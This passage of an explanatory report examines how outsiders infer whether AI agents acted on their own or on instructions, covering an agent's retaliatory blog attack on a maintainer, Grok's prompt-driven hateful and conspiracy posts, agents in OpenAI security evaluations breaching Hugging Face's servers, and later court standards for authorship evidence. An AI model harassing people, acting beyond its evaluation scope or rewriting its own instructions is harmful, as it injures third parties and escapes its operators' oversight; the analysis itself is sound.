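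Hardly anyone works for 59 hours without sleep, so software was almost certainly doing the work. But the operator could have sent a one-line order in the eighth hour without leaving any mark on GitHub, so the timeline is almost no help in deciding whether someone ordered the post. Shambaugh acknowledged that this was still unclear. The agent had commented that its operator stepped in only after the incident, telling it to stop arguing with maintainers. Shambaugh put little weight on the comment because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice.

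### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to operate the agent to send him a key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. Publishing on the blog similarly proves that the writer controlled the agent's accounts, but not what the writer had done a week earlier.

Shambaugh reports that the operator called the project a social experiment. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own reminders. The operator said they mostly sent it short messages, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied "you should act more professional". They didn't explain why they kept the agent running for another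 six days. As Shambaugh reproduces it, the denial includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not".

According to The Decoder, the operator also rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This would make a canary search harder, but it may hide less than the operator intended. If a hosted model wrote the attack, its provider received that night's version of the personality file and any instruction still in the conversation. A log of that call could settle most of the remaining questions, but Shambaugh had no records beyond the agent's activity on GitHub.

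### Whether the personality file explains the attack

The operator released a SOUL.md that opens with "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructs the agent to have strong opinions and champion free speech. The section headed "Don't stand down" includes the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file's one explicit rule is not to be an asshole or leak private information; everything else is "fair game".

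Shambaugh can easily see how an agent with these instructions would write a rant about someone who rejected its code, but he was also struck by how ordinary the file is. It contains no order to harm anyone and no jailbreak, meaning text written to bypass a model's safety training. Theahura, a blogger he quotes, suspected that the lines about being a god and about free speech played a part, but called the configuration "very tame".

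The fit between the file and the attack is weaker evidence than it looks. Before seeing the file, Shambaugh had explained the attack about as well using OpenClaw's default phrases and an imagined job description. If the default text could also have produced the attack, the attack isn't evidence that "Don't stand down" caused it. The file also contains instructions that discourage such an attack, such as "Charm over cruelty". One reader of Shambaugh's blog thought the attack was too unlike the agent's usual tone to be autonomous, and suspected that a person was using the agent to play a role.

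A better test would be to give many agents this file, with and without the disputed lines, reject their code, and count how often they retaliate. The rejected proposal and the discussion under it are public, so an experimenter could recreate part of the original situation. But nobody has identified the model that wrote the post, and Lynch and colleagues' labeling experiment showed that one sentence can greatly change one model's behavior and barely affect another's.

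It is also uncertain who wrote the disputed lines. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed. The misspellings "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest a human author, while other lines read like a model's writing. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any changes, so the operator should have heard about the agent's edits if it obeyed. A copy that the agent posted matches the operator's version except that it lacks the last several lines. The operator controlled the agent and could post on its blog, so this copy isn't independent confirmation.

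Shambaugh gives a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote the post or prompted it by hand in a chat session. His evidence against a human author is good. The research and the long posts came too quickly for manual work, and they had the typical style of a language model. The operator's own post had spelling mistakes and used curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones.

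None of this helps to decide whether the operator asked for the attack. Shambaugh relies partly on what happened afterwards. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which he considers inconsistent with trolling. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was supervising. These are reasonable inferences, but an operator who regretted an order might have behaved the same way. Only the operator's word and the agent's own comments support the claims that nobody ordered the attack or read it beforehand, and that the published file was the one in force on 11 February.

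### Posting times on Moltbook

Shambaugh supports the 5 percent scenario by citing a study of Moltbook, the social network for agents. He says it estimates that 54 percent of the activity came from humans posing as bots, but the study's result is narrower. In the study, *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents running on a schedule from agents someone was prompting. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook typically wake every four hours or more and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks this pattern.

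Li measured the rhythm of an agent's posts with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours has a CoV of 0.09. An agent with the same average but gaps of 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 12 hours has a CoV of 1.17. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had made the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and 29.9 percent as ambiguous. The human-influenced agents were about one in ten of all agents.

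Many autonomous agents would fail this test. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. In the long run, its CoV is √(1 − p), so it has to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. If it posts a quarter of the time, its CoV is 0.87, which Li's method treats as ambiguous even though nobody has intervened. An outage has a larger effect. Twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 48 give a CoV of 1.5, so the calculation has to leave out any gap that spans a shutdown.

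Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook after a security breach. Two other possible checks, the content of the agents' posts and their owners' Twitter profiles, had no detectable association with timing. The restart reset every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent in the days around the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after the restart, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents, which needed no reconfiguration, returning before the human operators. The two explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is not a convincing check.

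Other evidence undermines the idea that irregular timing means human involvement. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine were irregular by a lower cutoff of 0.7, yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest agent's was 0.012 seconds. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists ordinary reasons for an agent to act off schedule, such as a mention by another user, a retry after a rate limit, or a laptop shutting down. It argues that regular timing can be decisive evidence of automation, but irregular timing only suggests a human.

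Li also traced six themes that attracted attention outside Moltbook, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. But Li could classify only four of the six originators. If 15.3 percent of agents are autonomous, a random sample of four would include none about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Even a perfect version of this method would miss standing instructions. If an operator writes "post a manifesto against humanity" in SOUL.md, the agent can publish manifestos on a regular schedule, and the method would classify it as autonomous. Li acknowledges that an operator can have an agent post promotional content at regular intervals. At best, timing can show that someone intervened while the agent was running, which is disputed in the Rathbun case. That agent was regularly active around the attack, but it could also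 have received a message at any time.

Posting times gave better evidence that some accounts were connected. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li infers that one person ran all four, but concedes that their comments varied more than one would expect from a single operator.

### Grok and South Africa

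In the Moltbook and Rathbun cases, no company with access to the prompts explained what had happened. In 2025, xAI twice gave such an explanation for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how Grok began in May to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence. The users' questions clearly weren't the cause, and the sudden start suggested that xAI had changed something.

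Grok gave a more specific explanation when it told Fortune (2025) that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the claim. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got it to produce what it called its "verbatim" system prompt, which contained an instruction to the same effect. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* warned that chatbots often invent such text. Grok had also cited users' posts and news reports as evidence of tampering, so it may have been repeating other people's theories.

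xAI then confirmed the general idea. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* considered this an effective confirmation of the leading outside theory. But xAI disclosed neither the changed text nor who had changed it, so nobody outside the company can check the wording that Tufekci obtained. There is some reason for doubt. Her version told Grok to accept the claim, while several of its public replies noted that courts had rejected it. The model may have followed the instruction only in part, or it may have recited the instruction inaccurately.

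Outsiders had stronger evidence in an earlier incident. In February 2025, users read the reasoning Grok displayed when asked who spread the most misinformation on X. Czopek reports that it contained an instruction to ignore sources that named Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump, although the question was not about Grok's instructions. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had added the instruction, and the company reversed the change.

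After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025) presents a method for detecting a changed system prompt from outputs alone. In one test, the researchers compared the published Grok 4 prompt with a version they rewrote to favor a conservative Christian worldview, and they report that the method worked on this longer, more realistic prompt. The result is limited because it covers only one altered prompt, with a deliberate bias. An outsider using such a method would also need outputs from before the suspected change.

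### The three lines of July

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could examine a published prompt. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added a directive to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the directive on 8 July, and Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, thought the changes to Grok had encouraged the toxic posts.

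xAI gave a different explanation a few days later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement that a software update had brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's engineers had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused.

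The directive outsiders had blamed wasn't one of the three lines, although one of them resembled it. If the two were partly redundant, testing either alone could have made it look harmless. In the statement, xAI doesn't mention whether it tested the published directive or give the test posts, the number of runs, or the rates of hateful replies with and without each line. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate a probability of necessity or tell whether the lines had a large effect.

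xAI says the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. According to Czopek, Grok was already disowning its posts at around that time (6 p.m. Eastern). The published directive had been in place for longer than the update, so the sudden outburst on 8 July fits xAI's account somewhat better than the theory that the directive alone caused it. But a troll account had also posted that day about the deaths of children at a summer camp, which set off some of the worst replies. The end of the outburst doesn't help distinguish the explanations, because xAI disabled the chatbot and removed the directive on the same day.

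Outsiders could add the three lines to their own prompt, but they couldn't fully replay the incident because they lack the rest of the instructions and the code that put them together, and xAI had moved Grok to a new model on 9 July, before it released its findings. They also couldn't rule out a contribution from training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher named Messing thought it possible that Grok's training data had become more hateful but couldn't say without seeing it. The three lines could have been necessary for the posts even if training also played a part. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which is hard to explain as an echo of users' posts.

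Grok's explanations of its behavior were of mixed value. Its explanation in May, an instruction about South Africa, was correct at least in outline. Its explanation in July was "an earlier model iteration", whereas xAI attributed the behavior to old instructions.

### How two investigations became one

Outsiders had to take xAI's word for its findings, but in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, two companies held separate records that they could compare. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's servers. The company had analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and thought the system was built on software for security research. It didn't know which model was involved, and suggested either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both suggestions were wrong, because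 the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, in OpenAI's security evaluations.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the companies connected the breach to the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its internal systems. Its staff linked the activity to one of the evaluations but not to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

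This alone didn't prove that the incidents were the same. The agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to have left all three traces.

OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The announcement might have come later if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, because the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came from their attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was also both the operator and the vendor, so it could search its records without asking another company.

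### What publicized cases leave out

| Case | What outsiders inferred | Best evidence | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | An autonomous agent, possibly acting on its personality file | Public activity and control of the agent's blog | Whether the operator ordered the attack, and which file was in force |
| Grok, May 2025 | A changed prompt | xAI's statement | The wording and who wrote it |
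| Grok, July 2025 | The published "politically incorrect" directive | xAI's statement about its own experiments | How much each line mattered |
| Hugging Face | An autonomous agent with an unknown model | Matching records at two companies | Little about the source |

Outsiders got firm answers only from records or from an admission by the company responsible. Analysis of the agents' behavior could suggest that software was acting or that a prompt had changed, but it didn't identify an operator or show which line of the prompt caused an act. The Hugging Face case is the best supported because the two companies' records could be checked against each other. The matching records identified the source of the attack, but not an instruction that caused it.

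We can't estimate an error rate for this kind of inference from these four cases. Even if they were a random sample and outsiders had been right in three of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 19 to 99 percent. They are also far from random. Grok's replies about South Africa attracted attention because they had nothing to do with the questions, which also made a changed prompt easy to suspect. If a gym's agent made its messages slightly more guilt-inducing, few people would notice and nobody would publish an investigation. The sample also favors cases in which someone came forward. If outsiders blame the wrong instruction and the operator stays silent, the mistake may go unnoticed.

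Case reports also lack a comparison group. The airline and scammer tests covered many conversations, but the testers had no access to the prompts. In the Rathbun case, the prompt was published, but there was only one attack. Nobody has counted how many other OpenClaw agents had lines like "Don't stand down", had their code rejected, and moved on to another project. Without that number, or a replay on the right model, we can't tell whether the line made an attack more likely.

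## What courts have required of authorship evidence

Shambaugh published his percentages on a blog. In a trial, a judge would first have to decide whether the jury should hear them. Judges have faced a similar problem for decades in disputes over who wrote a document, such as a threatening letter or a text message. One side calls an expert who has compared the disputed text with others. In criminal trials, US judges have often let this expert point out similarities but not name the author.

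### How US courts test experts

The oldest test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 appeals decision that excluded the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, an expert may rely on a scientific method only if it is generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The judge doesn't have to evaluate the science but must decide whose acceptance counts, which matters because the practitioners of a weak method may all accept it. Selznick (2025), in *Forensic Linguistics*, lists Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states that still use this test.

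Federal courts stopped using it after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993), which made general acceptance one consideration among several. Judges now have to assess reliability themselves, and *Daubert* suggests that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether other experts have reviewed it and journals have published it
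- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for how to apply it
- whether the relevant scientific community accepts it

*Daubert* concerned scientists, and lower courts disagreed about whether it also covered engineers, accountants and other experts. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of every kind of expert but may choose which factors suit the case. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff, where a judge could ask whether other perfumers would regard the witness's training as adequate. Asking the witness to identify odors from unlabeled bottles would be a better test, but *Kumho Tire* doesn't require it.

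The judiciary wrote this approach into Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in 2000. An expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating the conditions as questions of weight instead of admissibility.

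The distinction between weight and admissibility can decide a case. Suppose an expert has never measured how often their method gives the wrong answer. If the judge treats this as a question of weight, the jury hears the expert's opinion and the other side has to challenge it in cross-examination. If the judge treats it as a question of admissibility, the jury may never hear the opinion.

### The stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

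Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on a computer program. The law is less clear when someone offers a program's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition result introduced by a witness who only "pressed the button". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's observation that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

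Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. Its original wording, given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026.

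The commenters disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. One witness searched the case law that January and found no case in which anyone had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because many rulings never appear in published opinions and some AI evidence, such as facial recognition, isn't generative.

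On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule and redrafted it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" because most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and the party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reported that the committee wanted time to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organize a symposium. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

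The committee scheduled the symposium for October. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, one of the questions was whether the country needs either Rule 707 or a companion draft, 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges can still exclude a program's output on other grounds, such as that it would mislead the jury, but no federal rule is written specifically for such output.

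### Threatening letters

Computer analysis of disputed letters reached US courts before *Daubert*. Judge Simmons's opinion in *United States v. Clifford* (1982) concerned a Pennsylvania man accused of mailing threats. An expert used computer programs to find similarities between the threatening letters and the man's other correspondence. Selznick writes that the trial court rejected the analysis as too undeveloped to trust, but a later judge, in the case described next, understood that prosecutors had never offered the testimony because they considered the technique suitable only for investigations. The appeals court let the jury compare the letters itself.

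Judge Bassler (2000) gave the fullest early ruling on an expert's comparison of writing, in *United States v. Van Wyk*. Prosecutors accused Roy Van Wyk of conspiring to send threats over six years, and wanted an FBI agent, James Fitzgerald, to testify that Van Wyk had written the disputed letters. Fitzgerald separated typed documents from handwritten ones, and documents known to be Van Wyk's from those in dispute. He read all 22 letters to get a feel for them, then used colors to mark punctuation and spelling, threats, interesting phrases, and words that people confuse, such as "there" and "their". He then charted which usages were correct and which were peculiar. In some disputed letters, for example, the writer had left out apostrophes or typed a comma or quotation mark in their place.

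Van Wyk's lawyers objected that the method was subjective and had no measurable standards, and that jurors could compare the letters without help. They also pointed out that Fitzgerald had begun specialized training only in 1998, had attended just three seminars on the subject, and had done only ten to twelve authorship analyses.

Bassler noted that Fitzgerald had no degree in linguistics, but accepted him as an expert because of his experience and let him describe specific similarities and say how often he had seen each peculiarity in his work. But Bassler barred him from telling the jury that one person had written all the disputed letters, or that Van Wyk was that person. Neither Fitzgerald nor the prosecutors could give an error rate or say how many samples the method needs. Only two other law enforcement officers had reviewed his results. The prosecution cited one article in support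 of the field, and Bassler couldn't tell whether its author was simply vouching for his own discipline. He also feared that jurors would give the opinion too much credit because it came from an FBI expert.

He based this compromise on three rulings about handwriting, including one from the trial of the Oklahoma City bomber, Timothy McVeigh. In those cases, too, experts were allowed to show the jury what they had found but not to say whose handwriting it was.

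Fitzgerald's report also drew on Van Wyk's history and on information about the four women who had received the letters. In the same ruling, Bassler barred this as disguised evidence of bad character. He thought Fitzgerald was in effect assuming that Van Wyk was the aggressor in order to argue that he wrote the letters, when the trial was supposed to determine whether he was the aggressor by deciding whether he wrote them.

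### Three letters about bombs

Fitzgerald was in court again a decade later, with a master's degree in linguistics and much more experience. In *United States v. Zajac*, Judge Waddoups (2010) had to decide what Fitzgerald could say about three one-page letters concerning pipe bombs in Salt Lake City and the Illinois towns of Hinsdale and Downers Grove. Fitzgerald claimed that one person had written all three letters "with a likelihood bordering on certainty", the highest of six levels on his scale, but he did not claim that this person was the defendant, Thomas Zajac.

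Fitzgerald's evidence was thin. All three letters followed standard grammar, used a colon and began some sentences with "And". The Hinsdale and Salt Lake City letters also shared seven similar phrases. The Downers Grove and Salt Lake City letters both marked a footnote with an asterisk, which he considered very unusual. He had searched an FBI database of more than 2,500 threatening communications and found this use of an asterisk in only two.

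Zajac's lawyers called William Eggington, who chaired the linguistics department at Brigham Young University. He made several objections:

- Research by the linguist Carole Chaski, prompted by the *Van Wyk* ruling, had found that a reliable attribution needs at least five documents.
- Most of the similarities were standard English, which any careful writer would use.
- Fitzgerald had left out differences. The Hinsdale letter used "would" in the subjunctive three times and the others never did, and one letter said "we" where the others said "I".
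- The FBI database contained no baseline of letters by known authors, so a match in it had little meaning.
- Fitzgerald knew before he started that police had linked the three bombings and found Zajac's fingerprint. Someone without this information should have done the comparison.

Waddoups excluded all testimony about the Downers Grove letter. He found "too great an analytical gap" between the evidence and the opinion, quoting a 1997 Supreme Court case. He let Fitzgerald describe similarities between the other two letters, but did not let him tell the jury that one person had written them or that the author was a native English speaker in their mid-thirties or older.

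Waddoups treated the five-document minimum as irrelevant to testimony about similarities, because Chaski's research was about identifying authors. This reasoning is hard to defend, since a jury would mainly use the similarities to decide whether one person wrote both letters. If two pages are too little for an expert to draw that conclusion, they are also too little for jurors, who know less about how common each feature is. The compromise stops the expert from overstating the conclusion, but it leaves the hardest part of the inference to the jurors.

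Omitting differences also distorts the list of similarities. Suppose an analyst can check 300 features, and two letters by different people have a 2 percent chance of sharing each one. On average, the letters will share six by chance. If the analyst reports only those six and assumes that a single author would always repeat them, each feature gets a likelihood ratio of 50. Multiplied together, the six ratios wrongly favor a common author by about 16 billion to 1. To prevent this, the analyst has to choose the features before reading the disputed text or count the mismatches as well.

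Bassler left the doubts about Fitzgerald's training to cross-examination, and Waddoups did the same with the charges of bias and most of the objections to the method. Under the 2023 wording of Rule 702, a judge would have less excuse for treating an unproven method as a question of weight, though the burden of proof was formally the same in both cases.

### Later US rulings

Selznick discusses six later rulings on whether a linguist could testify about authorship. Her list is incomplete because it omits *Zajac* and because many courts admit such testimony without publishing an opinion.

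| Case | Dispute | What the linguist could tell the court |
|---|---|---|
| *McGuire* (New Jersey, 2011) | Murder trial; an anonymous note blamed the victim's sister | How the note compared with the defendant's writing; each side had an expert |
| *Fahlman* (California, 2012) | Will contest | That the dead man had not written a key letter |
| *Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | Criminal trial | Similarities, but not who the author was; another linguist described differences |
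| *Dutcher* (Utah, 2019) | Civil suit | No restrictions |
| *Masters* (California, 2019) | Prisoner's challenge to a conviction | That the prisoner had probably not written documents used against him |
| *Kleiman* (Florida, 2020) | Civil suit | That the disputed and known documents probably had the same author |

The judges were more permissive when nobody's conviction depended on the authorship opinion, or when the opinion helped the prisoner. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, but it would make sense because a wrong attribution in a criminal trial can send someone to prison, and prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

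Courts also resisted experts less when the experts ruled someone out as the writer. Either conclusion requires knowing how much that person's style varies, but identifying them as the writer also requires knowing how many other people write the same way. The linguist in *Fahlman*, for example, didn't have to say who had written the letter.

Most of these cases involved stylistic analysis, in which a trained reader looks for telling features, as Fitzgerald did. In *McGuire*, the defense had a computational linguist, who counts features with a program and can report an error rate. Chaski, who also works this way, describes three hearings between the late 1990s and 2008 after which courts let her testify. Selznick finds that published rulings generally don't distinguish between the two approaches, so an expert who has measured an error rate may gain little from it.

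### A clue for a search warrant

The best-known success of stylistic analysis never had to pass these tests. For 17 years, the Unabomber mailed or planted bombs across the United States. In 1995, newspapers published his 35,000-word manifesto. David Kaczynski thought it sounded like his brother Theodore and gave the FBI some of Theodore's writings. Fitzgerald and his colleagues compared them with the manifesto. Selznick recounts that both the manifesto and Theodore's writings reversed the usual proverb, putting eating one's cake before having it.

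FBI agents described the comparison in their application for a warrant to search Theodore Kaczynski's Montana cabin. A warrant requires only probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime, and the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply to the application. Kaczynski's lawyers later tried to suppress what the agents had found, and a defense linguist argued that the comparison was weak. In 1997 the judge refused to suppress the evidence because the application as a whole, including the brother's suspicions and facts about Kaczynski's life, justified the search.

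Once agents found bomb parts and a copy of the manifesto in the cabin, the case against Kaczynski no longer depended on stylistic evidence such as a shared proverb. If the attribution behind the warrant had been wrong, agents would have searched someone's home without justification, but they would have discovered the mistake quickly. A jury that convicts on a stylistic comparison has no similar way to discover an error.

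### Text messages in an English court

Judges in England and Wales have traditionally been more willing to admit expert evidence and leave its faults to cross-examination. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed a statutory test of reliability. The government declined to legislate, but since 2014 the Criminal Practice Directions have listed factors that a criminal court may consider, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty, what other experts think of the material, and whether the expert followed established practice. A court can also ask whether the expert explained how safe the inference is, whether they had all the relevant information, and where their opinion falls within the range of expert views.

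These factors resemble *Daubert*'s but put more emphasis on whether the expert has explained the uncertainty. Fitzgerald's testimony in *Zajac* would have had trouble meeting several of them. He didn't explain how the asterisk and a few phrases could support near certainty, and he left out features that counted against his conclusion.

Even very short texts can serve as authorship evidence, as a murder case from before these factors existed shows. Jenny Nicholl, a 19-year-old from North Yorkshire, disappeared in the summer of 2005. Messages later sent from her phone suggested that she had run away, but prosecutors argued that David Hodgson had killed her and sent them. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared the messages with earlier texts by both people. Nicholl wrote "myself", for example, while the disputed messages had "meself", which fitted Hodgson's usage. Coulthard concluded that Nicholl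 probably hadn't written the messages and that they were compatible with Hodgson's style. A jury convicted Hodgson in 2008, although nobody had found Nicholl's body.

The evidence was stronger for excluding Nicholl than for identifying Hodgson, because many people in northern England say "meself" and some of them write it. The evidence became useful against Hodgson because other evidence had already narrowed the possible senders of the messages to him and Nicholl.

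Selznick makes the same point with blood types. About 40 million people have AB-negative, the rarest of the common types, so it can't identify anyone by itself. But if police have narrowed a crime to three suspects and only one has the type found at the scene, the match is strong evidence against that person, as long as the culprit is one of the three.

### The demand for measured error rates

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic methods that match features such as fingerprints, bite marks and marks on bullets. Its main argument was that experience and confidence can't establish that a method works. Researchers have to test many examiners on samples whose origin only the researchers know, then count the mistakes. The report didn't cover authorship, but the argument applies to any expert who judges whether two samples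 have the same source.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found that even fingerprint examiners made more mistakes than many jurors would expect. Their false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. PCAST also found that bite mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards, although courts had admitted it for decades.

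By this standard, a long career is weak evidence. Fitzgerald told the court in *Zajac* that he had worked on 3,000 to 4,000 cases, but had looked specifically at common authorship in only 50 or 60. Even if someone had checked 60 of his conclusions and found no errors, his true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 correct conclusions in a row. In real cases, examiners seldom learn the truth from a source that their own opinion hasn't influenced.

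The history of voiceprints, graphs of a person's voice, shows why judges shouldn't treat a method's earlier admission in court as proof that it is reliable. Several US courts accepted voiceprints in the 1960s and 1970s, while others refused. According to Selznick, acceptance fell sharply after *Daubert*. In 2003, a federal court in Texas found that the method couldn't reliably separate differences between two speakers from variation in one person's voice, and that its error rate depended heavily on the recording and the examiner.

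Janet Ainsworth, a law professor, and Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, are more optimistic about authorship analysis. Their 2019 article, *Who Wrote This?*, presents the modern form of it as a model for valid forensic science. Texts of known authorship are plentiful, so researchers can test a program on thousands of them and publish its errors, whereas methods for comparing bite marks are much harder to test.

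The resulting figures apply only to conditions like those of the test. Selznick describes a comparison of 39 computational methods in which a weighted combination chose correctly between two possible authors up to 97 percent of the time, given enough text. If that accuracy is the same for both authors, an answer of "A" is about 32 times as likely when A wrote the text as when B did. It is not evidence that A wrote the text instead of some third person. Accuracy falls when samples are shorter, there are more candidates, or the texts are of different kinds, such as a text message compared with journal articles.

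### What practitioners reply

Stylistic analysts answer that counting also involves subjective judgment, because someone has to choose what the program counts. Computational linguists warn of this too. Gerald McMenamin, whose protocol Fitzgerald followed, argues that an analyst must describe a writer's style before measuring it. Otherwise, a program may treat a writer's choice as random when it depends on the audience or the situation.

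This is a good reason to combine careful reading with counting, but human readers still need to be tested. Researchers can give them texts of known authorship as easily as they can give them to a program. Selznick acknowledges that there seem to be no studies comparing stylistic linguists with ordinary people at identifying authors. She also quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Solan as saying that intuitive experts are "not provably less reliable" than those who use algorithms. Solan may be right, but Rule 702 requires the party offering the expert to show reliability, and a lack of proof against a method doesn't show that it is reliable.

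Two competent linguists could reach opposite conclusions from a single ransom note in the 1932 Lindbergh kidnapping, depending on how each judged the evidence. The writer capitalized "Mony" as in German, used "gut" for "good", and put the dollar sign after the number. These features fit Bruno Hauptmann, the German immigrant executed for the crime. But the writer also spelled "signature" and "indication" correctly while misspelling "where" and "ready", and used English word order throughout. Selznick thinks another analyst might suspect someone imitating a German.

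Selznick proposes judging the two approaches by different standards. Computational linguists would have to meet the *Daubert* factors, while stylistic analysts would count as experts with "other specialized knowledge", like a fraud examiner who recognizes warning signs. She would ask about the stylistic analysts' training, whether anyone outside the field relies on their work, and whether they considered other explanations.

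Some of her evidence that stylistic analysis would pass is circular. She cites police use of the method as support from outside the field, but Bassler counted it as a weakness that only law enforcement had approved it. She also cites earlier court decisions as evidence that the field is reliable, but those courts had no error rates either. Practitioners also have little reason to test a method if courts admit it more easily because nobody has tested it.

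### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Many forensic statisticians want experts to stop naming sources and instead report a likelihood ratio, as Mosteller and Wallace did for the disputed *Federalist* essays. The jury would weigh this ratio together with the other evidence. An expert might testify that the similarities are 20 times more probable if the defendant wrote the letter than if someone else from the same region did. This keeps the expert from deciding the case and requires them to specify the alternative author.

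A likelihood ratio also makes the expert's claim testable. If an expert compares many pairs of texts, half of them by the same author, then about 20 out of 21 of the pairs given a ratio of about 20 should have the same author. No similar check is possible for "a likelihood bordering on certainty". Selznick gives a five-level scale for stylistic analysts, on which "exceptionally distinctive" means there is only a remote possibility that two people share the features. The levels have no numbers, so two analysts could mean very different things by the same words.

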